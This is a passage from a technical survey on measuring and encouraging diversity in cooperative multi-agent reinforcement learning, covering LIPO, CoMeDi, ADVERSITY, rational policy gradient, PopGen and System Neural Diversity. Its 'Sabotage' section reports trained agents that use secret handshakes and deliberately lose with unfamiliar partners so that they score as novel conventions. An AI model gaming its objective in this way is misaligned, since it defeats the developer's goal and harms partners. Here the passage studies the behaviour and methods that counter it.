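where j runs over the other teams, and λ sets how much a low cross-play return is worth. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, introduced a method of this kind, LIPO. They argue that incompatible policies cannot be similar, since swapping nearly identical agents would hardly change the return. LIPO also rewards variation in how each team carries out its solution. In several games with more than one goal, it found more solutions than earlier methods did. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, agents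 trained with its populations were more robust, as Charakorn and colleagues report.

Training for low cross-play return solves the problem in Blind Bandits. Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, trains each new team to earn a high return by itself and a low return with the most compatible earlier team. Suppose the first team has learned one of the 16 sequences worth S. With equal weight on both goals, another of the 16 scores S − S = 0, because its players also earn S with the first team. The sequence worth G scores G − 0 = G. Across ten seeds, the second team consistently learned the sequence worth G.

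However, compatibility does not always sort teams into groups. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 3 and earn 1 if their numbers differ by at most one, and 0 otherwise. A team that always plays (2, 2) is fully compatible with a team that always plays (1, 1) and with one that always plays (3, 3), but those two teams earn 0 when paired with each other. Lost cross-play return is therefore not a metric, and the theorem about one-by-one learning does not apply to it. In this game, a learner that starts with (2, 2) finds no incompatible team.

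### Sabotage

A team can also easily get a low cross-play return without learning a new strategy. It can develop a handshake, a harmless opening move by which its members recognise each other. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, one cook puts a plate in an odd place, and a teammate knows to pick it up. If the partner leaves the plate there, the cook treats the partner as a stranger and stops helping. The handshake takes almost nothing off the team's self-play return, and the training program counts the team as a new convention even if it cooks exactly as before.

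Cui and colleagues measured such behaviour in Hanabi, counting it as sabotage when an agent played a card that it could tell was unplayable. They trained new agents to be incompatible with each of four existing ones, using either a simplified version of LIPO or their own method, ADVERSITY. The simplified LIPO paired the learner with the existing agent in a quarter of the games and reversed the reward in those games. Both methods produced agents that scored about 24 out of 25 in self-play.

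| Existing agent | Sabotages per game, simple method | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY | Cross-play score, simple method | Cross-play score, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prefers hints about rank** | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| **Prefers hints about colour** | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.98 |
| **Imitates human players** | 2.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 7.48 |
| **Uses off-belief learning** | 2.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 9.07 |

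The simple method's agents deliberately lose the game, which makes them almost perfectly incompatible with the existing agents. The method therefore looks better than ADVERSITY if judged by cross-play score alone. Its agents also sabotaged partners they had never met, about 1.6 times per game. ADVERSITY's sabotage rate is close to the 0.057 per game that ordinary off-belief agents reach through mistakes and risky bets. ADVERSITY's agents still differed in recognisable ways. For example, those trained against the agent that prefers rank hints used colour hints to mark playable cards.

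ADVERSITY prevents an agent from telling whom it is playing with. Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so the same observations fit many different deals. At each step, the training program draws one of these deals afresh and plays the next two moves on it. In some steps, it draws the deal as if the existing agent had made all the earlier moves, has that agent reply to the learner, and reverses the reward. In the others, the learner plays with itself for the normal reward, and the program draws the deal as if a simpler policy had made the earlier moves, so the learner can't build up private codes. Because the program chooses between these two cases anew at every step, the learner can't tell from earlier moves whether the reward is about to be reversed.

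This requires hidden information, turns, publicly visible actions and a lot of computing. Overcooked has no equivalent of a new draw of hidden cards, because both cooks see the whole kitchen. Some of its situations can also arise only between strangers.

### Mixed play and the test with people

CoMeDi uses mixed play to counter sabotage. Until a randomly chosen moment in an episode, it draws each player's action from either the new team or an earlier one. After that, the new team plays with itself and learns to maximise the normal reward. The new team therefore practises recovering from situations where the handshake failed, and an agent that stops helping in those situations loses reward.

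Sarkar and colleagues tested this on a beam with five positions. At each of two steps, both players must move one or two positions, and they do best if they land together. The highest possible score is 2. Without mixed play, the second team scored 1.62 by itself, and a player stepped off the beam in 16% of games with the first team. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, the second team scored 2.00 and nobody stepped off. With a weight of 1, it often repeated the first team's behaviour, and 24% of cross-play games were perfect. The weight has to be large enough to prevent sabotage but small enough to let the second team learn a new convention.

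To test this with people, the researchers trained populations of eight conventions in Overcooked, then trained one agent per population to handle all eight. Each of 25 people played two 40-second rounds with every such agent in two kitchens. The table gives average scores.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| **CoMeDi** | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| **CoMeDi without mixed play** | 2.48 | 4.28 |
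| **Action-based diversity** | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| **Self-play** | 2.08 | 3.68 |

Mixed play is the only difference between the first two rows, so it probably accounts for the improvement of 1.20 in Coordination Ring. In that kitchen, an expert human partner averaged 3.25, significantly less than CoMeDi (p = 0.045). But only one expert took part, and played with eight other people, so this is weak evidence that CoMeDi is a better partner than humans in general.

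The researchers also trained a classifier to match situations from the human games to the eight conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 people mostly followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, while three mostly followed the eighth and two mostly followed the third. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout. The final agent has no memory, so it sometimes broke a pattern it had established with a person earlier in the game.

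### Requiring rational behaviour

Mixed play makes it harder to recognise a stranger, but some sabotage works without recognition. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show this with a one-step game:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

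The two optimal modes are (1, 1) and (2, 3), and players from teams with different modes earn 0. If the (1, 1) team changes to (1, 2), it loses 0.1 in self-play, but one of the two mixed pairs earns −1. The change therefore raises the objective above for any λ above 0.1. Agent 2's second action is worse than its first whatever agent 1 does, so the change achieves nothing except a lower score with other teams. The agents observe nothing before they act, so hiding the partner's identity can't help.

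Lauffer and colleagues instead require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Agent 2's second action does not meet this requirement. Their method, rational policy gradient, gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent is trained only to earn the highest return with its manipulator, so it is not rewarded for sabotage. The manipulator calculates how its behaviour will change the agent's policy over the next updates, and adjusts that behaviour so that the resulting agents score well in self-play and badly in cross-play. After training, the program discards the manipulators.

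In Overcooked's Cramped Room, adversarial diversity without this requirement produced agents that scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. CoMeDi's agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Videos show both kinds of agent blocking the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play.

This seems to conflict with CoMeDi's good results with people in the same kitchen. The two studies trained their populations separately, which may explain the difference. Another likely reason is that the agent people played with learned from recordings of each convention in self-play, where sabotage doesn't occur. A population can therefore contain saboteurs and still be useful for training, if the final agent learns only from self-play games.

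Another experiment by Lauffer and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion, drawn from the score of 240 in cross-play, that Cramped Room has very little real diversity. They used the same approach to search for a rational partner that would do badly with one fixed self-play agent, and found one that scored 4.6 with it. The fixed agent expected both cooks to move clockwise, while the new partner moved counterclockwise, so the kitchen does have incompatible conventions. The agents that scored 240 had also spent a small part of their training with each other, which encourages them to adapt.

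The rationality requirement can also fail to exclude sabotage. If some partner can hold the return at zero whatever the agent does, every policy is a best response to that partner, so even sabotage counts as rational. The training method seems to avoid this in practice, because an agent learns nothing from a partner with whom all its actions earn the same return. The researchers have no proof that the method converges to rational policies, and it runs about three times slower than ordinary adversarial diversity.

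### Describing strategies in words

People would describe the ten equivalent sequences in the first example in the same words. PopGen, the October 2026 method with which Teiletche and colleagues turn a language model's descriptions of play into programs, builds on this. To measure diversity, another model converts each description into a list of numbers, e, of length 1. The diversity of a set of K descriptions is the average distance between them:

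D = 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ √( 2(1 − eₖ · eₗ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs. The distance is 0 for identical lists and √2 for lists at right angles. To avoid descriptions that are varied but useless, the language model writes more than it needs and then selects the best. A model that can interpret images then checks whether each program plays as described.

Sets of 30 descriptions had an average diversity of 0.73, compared with 0.45 when the model wrote each description without knowing the others. A language model graded the more diverse descriptions lower for quality, with an average of 12.7 out of 15 compared with 14.5 for those written independently.

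The researchers also compared PopGen with other sources of training partners in four games. The table gives the average return over five runs with the worst scripted test partner.

| Training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator and prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PopGen** | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| **CoMeDi** | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| **Maximum Entropy Population** | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
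| **Different seeds and training stages** | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |

In Rendezvous, two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks, so it is the closest of these games to a pure choice of convention. PopGen and CoMeDi did equally well there. The Overcooked result is uncertain, because PopGen's standard deviation of 44.6 is larger than its average. There is clearer evidence that PopGen's agents learned to share the work. They divided their effort almost evenly among four kitchen tasks, while CoMeDi's agents spent 68% of theirs putting onions in pots.

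The test may favour PopGen because both its training partners and the test partners were programs with recognisable roles. The formula also measures differences between descriptions, but a program may not behave as described. The programs matched their descriptions in 66% of test episodes, compared with 43% for neural networks trained on rewards written by a language model.

### Comparing the measures

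Four pairs of teams show how the measures differ. In each pair, each team always succeeds on its own, and the two teams never produce the same trajectory.

| How the two teams differ | Trajectory divergence | State distance | Loss in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An idle player presses different buttons** | log 2 | none | none |
| **One takes route A and the other route B, with the second robot always following the first** | log 2 | large | none |
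| **"Light on" means "cat" in one team and "dog" in the other** | log 2 | small | large |
| **Same strategy, but each team has its own handshake and sabotages strangers** | log 2 | small | large |

Divergence needs only the policies' action probabilities, but it gives the same result in all four cases. State distance needs a choice of features and a scale. Cross-play return needs the reward and a way to run mixed teams. Cross-play return can also be low simply because agents meet unfamiliar states, as Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked. Comparing descriptions needs a model that can identify the important differences in the game, and it misses any strategy the model fails to identify.

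Which errors matter depends on why a developer wants diversity. If a landslide may close a route, both teams in the second pair are worth keeping, but selecting by cross-play would discard one of them. If the agent will play with unfamiliar partners, the third pair matters most, and state distance could easily fail to distinguish its teams.

None of the three columns distinguishes the third pair from the fourth. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the agents could have done better with the stranger without doing worse with their own teammates. The saboteurs could have, by playing as usual, but Bob couldn't, because he can't know that his new partner uses the opposite code.

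## Is difference between teammates the same as covering several solutions?

Papers on cooperative learning use "diversity" for both how much a team's members differ and how many modes its joint policy covers. Neither quantity determines the other. If an XOR team always plays (1, 2), its members differ as much as two agents can, but the team covers one mode and has a trajectory entropy of 0. If the agents instead choose their actions by separate coin tosses, their policies are identical and the entropy is log 4, although the team fails half the time.

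Identical agents can cover both modes without failing. Suppose they choose one after the other, as in an auto-regressive policy, in an order drawn at random for each episode. Both follow the same rule, tossing a coin if nobody has chosen yet and otherwise taking the free action. Each agent then plays each action half the time, and the team has an entropy of log 2 and a return of 1.

### System Neural Diversity

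Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, define a measure of the difference between teammates. They let the team play, collect the observations that all the agents receive, and compare what agents i and j would do at each observation o:

d(i, j) = average over o of W₂( πⁱ(· | o), πʲ(· | o) )

W₂ is a version of the earth mover's distance. If both agents' actions follow bell curves with means μᵢ and μⱼ and standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, it equals √( |μᵢ − μⱼ|² + |σᵢ − σⱼ|² ). System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the average distance over all pairs of the n teammates:

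SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over pairs with i < j

If we label the XOR actions −1 and +1, the largest possible distance is 2.

| XOR team | SND | Trajectory entropy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always the same solution** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Either solution, by a shared coin** | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| **Separate coins** | 0 | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| **One after the other, in random order** | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |

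Agents that choose independently and observe nothing cannot cover several solutions when the difference between them is greatest. SND reaches its maximum of 2 only if one agent always plays −1 and the other always plays +1. Their joint action then never varies, so the entropy is 0.

SND doesn't count roles either. In a navigation task where every agent had its own goal, SND stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the team grew from two agents to eight. When half the team went to one goal and half to another, it fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight, because more pairs of agents behaved alike. For n agents in g equal groups, with a distance of x between groups and none within them, the formula gives

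SND = x · n(g − 1) / ( g(n − 1) )

The measure also misses differences that come from what agents observe. Two agents that share a network with their identity as an input can behave differently, but their SND is 0 because the network gives both the same output for the same input. In one task, two robots joined by an unevenly loaded bar had to pass through a gap. Shared and separate networks both earned the highest reward, since the shared network could infer each robot's role from how it moved. Only the separate networks had a high SND, and they coped better when Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on which agent carries out which behaviour.

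Entropy can also measure the difference between teammates. Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the trajectory distributions of individual teammates, rather than those of whole teams. This divergence is log 2 for the first two teams in the table and 0 for the last two, so, like SND, it does not distinguish between the teams in either pair.

To encourage several conventions, a developer has to compare teams. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) compares each agent with the agents in the same position on other teams, and rewards actions that are rare for that position. Two XOR teams with the same convention get no bonus, however much teammates differ, while every agent gets a bonus of log 2 if the teams have opposite conventions.

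### Robots in a changing wind

In their main experiment, Bettini and colleagues repeatedly disrupted training with a headwind. Two simulated robots earned a shared reward for moving north at 0.5 metres per second while staying one metre apart. The wind began after 100 training iterations, stopped after 400 and returned after 600. Only one of the robots could shield the other from the wind by moving in front of it, and neither could observe which of them had the shield.

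Before the wind, robots with separate networks moved side by side, and their SND was at most 0.5. During the first windy period, they learned to line up behind the shield, and their reward and SND rose. When the wind stopped, their reward returned to its original level, but they kept the new formation and their SND stayed higher. When the wind returned, they earned the highest reward immediately. Robots with a shared network never learned to use the shield. The results are averages over 11 seeds.

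Bettini and colleagues call the retained formation "latent resilience" and point out that it did not show up in the reward. It did show up in SND, although a plot of the robots' positions would also have shown it. The experiment is also a clear example of teammates differing without covering several solutions. In calm weather, the two formations are almost equally good, and the windy period moved the team from one to the other. There is no sign that the team could still use both. It did well in the second windy period because the one formation it had kept happened to suit the wind.

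### Setting the difference in advance

A developer can also fix SND at a chosen value D. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build each agent's policy from a shared part and an individual deviation:

πⁱ(o) = π_shared(o) + (D / D̂) · δⁱ(o)

In the simplest version, these are the mean actions. D̂ is the SND of the deviations δⁱ before scaling. The shared part cancels when we compare two agents, and the factor D/D̂ multiplies every distance equally, so the team's SND is D̂ · D/D̂ = D. In training, the program estimates D̂ from recent data, so the team's SND is only approximately D. Unlike a diversity bonus, the method doesn't change the reward.

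The right value of D depends on the task. In a test from the SND paper, four agents had to turn a rowboat, with two on each side and no information about who sat where. The best policy is for the two sides to push in opposite directions with full force. This puts the groups a distance of 2 apart, which gives an SND of 4/3 under the formula for groups. Agents held at that value got the best reward. Unconstrained agents found a similar solution but took longer, and values of 0.5 and 2 lowered the reward. The experiment used only three seeds, and the best value could be calculated beforehand, which is rarely possible. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adjusts D during training according to the team's average reward.

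SND compares every pair of agents, and a team of 100 has 4,950 pairs. Ray (2026), in *Graph-SND*, found that an estimate from a random tenth of the pairs tracked the full measure throughout a training run and took about a tenth of the time. Sampling pairs to control diversity among 50 agents also kept SND within 1% of the target, with no clear change in reward.

In XOR with actions between −1 and +1, setting D to 2 would prevent the agents from both tossing coins, leaving only the two conventions. But SND is the same for both conventions, so separate runs could still learn opposite ones, and each team would use only one.

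### Trajectory Entropy Exploration

*Toward Efficient Multi-Agent Exploration with Trajectory Entropy Maximization* (Li and Zhu, 2025) presents a method for agents that share a network and therefore tend to explore in similar ways. The method gives teammates a bonus for being far apart, although its name suggests that it measures coverage.

The method first trains an encoder that turns each agent's history of observations into a list of numbers, or a point in a learned space. Each agent also has a learned identity vector. Training moves an agent's point towards its own identity vector and moves the other agents' points away from it. At each step, agent i then receives the bonus

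rᵢ = log( 1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ⁿ )

where cᵢ is its point, the sum runs over the k teammates whose points are nearest, and n is the number of agents. The bonus is large if the agent's history differs from those of even its most similar teammates.

Li and Zhu derive this bonus from the nearest-neighbour entropy estimator, but use one point per agent instead of one per episode, so it does not estimate the entropy of the joint trajectory distribution. An XOR team that always plays (1, 2) can earn the same bonus in every episode as a team that alternates between the two solutions, because the agents are equally far apart in both teams. A bonus for joint variety would have a different problem. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* describes how hard it is to determine how much each agent contributed to the joint entropy.

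The exponent differs from the standard estimator too, because Li and Zhu use the number of agents n instead of the dimension of the space. In a formula that contained only log ρⁿ, where ρ is a distance, this would merely rescale the bonus. In their actual bonus, which adds 1 and averages before taking the logarithm, it changes how distances compare:

| Distance to the nearest teammate, with k = 1 | Bonus with 4 agents | Bonus with 20 agents |
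|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.06 | 0.000001 |
| **2** | 2.83 | 13.86 |

Because the encoder's training separates the agents, the distance between two points could be large even if the agents' behaviour differed only slightly.

The method works well for exploration, though. Li and Zhu added it to QMIX and compared it with nine other methods, including plain QMIX. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

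| Task | QMIX alone | Best of the nine | QMIX with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pac-Men** | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| **StarCraft, corridor** | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| **StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z** | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| **Football, three attackers against one defender and a keeper** | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

In Pac-Men, four agents start in the middle of a maze and collect dots from four rooms at different distances. With QMIX alone, several agents crowded into the nearest room, but adding the bonus led each agent to a different room. If each room needs one agent, the team can assign agents to rooms in 24 ways, and a team that always used the same assignment would receive at least as large a bonus as one that used all 24.

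The bonus also helped on StarCraft maps where units do well by acting alike and all firing at one enemy. On 5m_vs_6m, it raised the return from 0.65 to 0.92. The improvements may therefore come from wider exploration during training rather than lasting differences between teammates.

### When unlike teammates earn more

Difference is useful only if the reward favours it. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study teams that divide their effort among several tasks. Agent i puts a share rᵢⱼ of its effort into task j, and its shares add up to 1. A function T turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and a function U combines the M scores into the team's reward:

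R = U( T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M) )

Neither function depends on the order of its inputs, and more effort never lowers the reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

The gain depends on whether T favours even or uneven effort. A function is Schur-concave if making its inputs more even, without changing their total, never lowers its value. It is strictly Schur-convex if making them more even always lowers its value. Amir and colleagues prove that:

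- If T is Schur-concave, the gain is 0.
- If T is strictly Schur-convex and U rises with every score, the gain is positive, unless identical agents can do their best only by all working full-time on one task.

The proofs keep the total effort on each task fixed and redistribute it among the agents. If T is larger when effort is even, sharing each task equally can't lower any score, so identical agents do as well as any others. If T is larger when effort is uneven, concentrating the work among fewer agents raises the scores.

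For example, take two agents and two tasks, let a task's score be the sum of the squared efforts, and let the reward be the sum of the square roots of the scores. If both agents put a share c into task 1, they earn

√(2c²) + √(2(1 − c)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

for every c. If each takes one task, they earn 1 + 1 = 2, so the gain is about 0.59. If the reward is simply the sum of the scores, the exception applies. The agents can earn the maximum of 2 by both working full-time on the same task, and the gain is 0.

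XOR is another case. Each agent chooses one task, a task's score is the highest effort on it, and the reward is the lower of the two scores, so the team earns 1 only if the agents choose different tasks. Identical agents that choose the same task earn 0, so the gain is 1. However, this definition doesn't allow agents to randomise. If identical agents could toss separate coins, they would earn ½ on average, which would halve the gain. The trained teams also showed a gain of exactly 1, which suggests the researchers scored each shared policy by its most probable action.

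To test the predictions, Amir and colleagues trained teams with separate networks and teams with a shared network, then subtracted the shared network's return from that of the separate networks. The table shows part of their results over nine seeds. In the first game, four agents divide their effort among four tasks. In the others, two agents move towards two goals or chase two escapees.

| U across tasks, T within a task | Four tasks, predicted | Four tasks, measured | Two goals | Two escapees |
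|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum, maximum** | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 3.47 |
| **Mean, maximum** | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| **Mean, mean** | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| **Maximum, minimum** | 0 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The theory predicts a gain in the first two rows, and the measurements mostly agree. The value of 0.36 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.44. Some gains are slightly negative because separate networks take longer to learn to act alike. A football exercise gave similar results, although the task-allocation reward was only part of the total. Separate networks gained 1.76 with the minimum and maximum, but they gained only 0.01 with the mean for both.

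The researchers also let a program adjust the reward to maximize the gain. In the two-goal task, the program found the combination the theory favours, with a T that rewards uneven effort and a U that rewards even scores.

A positive gain doesn't mean that agents need separate networks. When agents with a shared network could sense their teammates at a greater distance, the gain in the two-goal task disappeared, because they could see where their teammates were heading and split up.

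In this model, a positive gain also implies that the game has several best solutions. Every best plan then has at least two agents that divide their effort differently. T doesn't depend on the order of the agents, so swapping those two agents' parts gives a different plan with the same reward. XOR's two solutions are related in this way, as are the 24 solutions of the four-agent permutation game. When a reward favours unlike teammates, the agents therefore have to agree on who does what, but a team can earn the whole gain with only one of the solutions.

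Conversely, a game can have several best solutions without requiring teammates to differ. If the team earns 1 when everyone chooses the same task and 0 otherwise, every task gives a best solution, and identical agents can earn the full reward.
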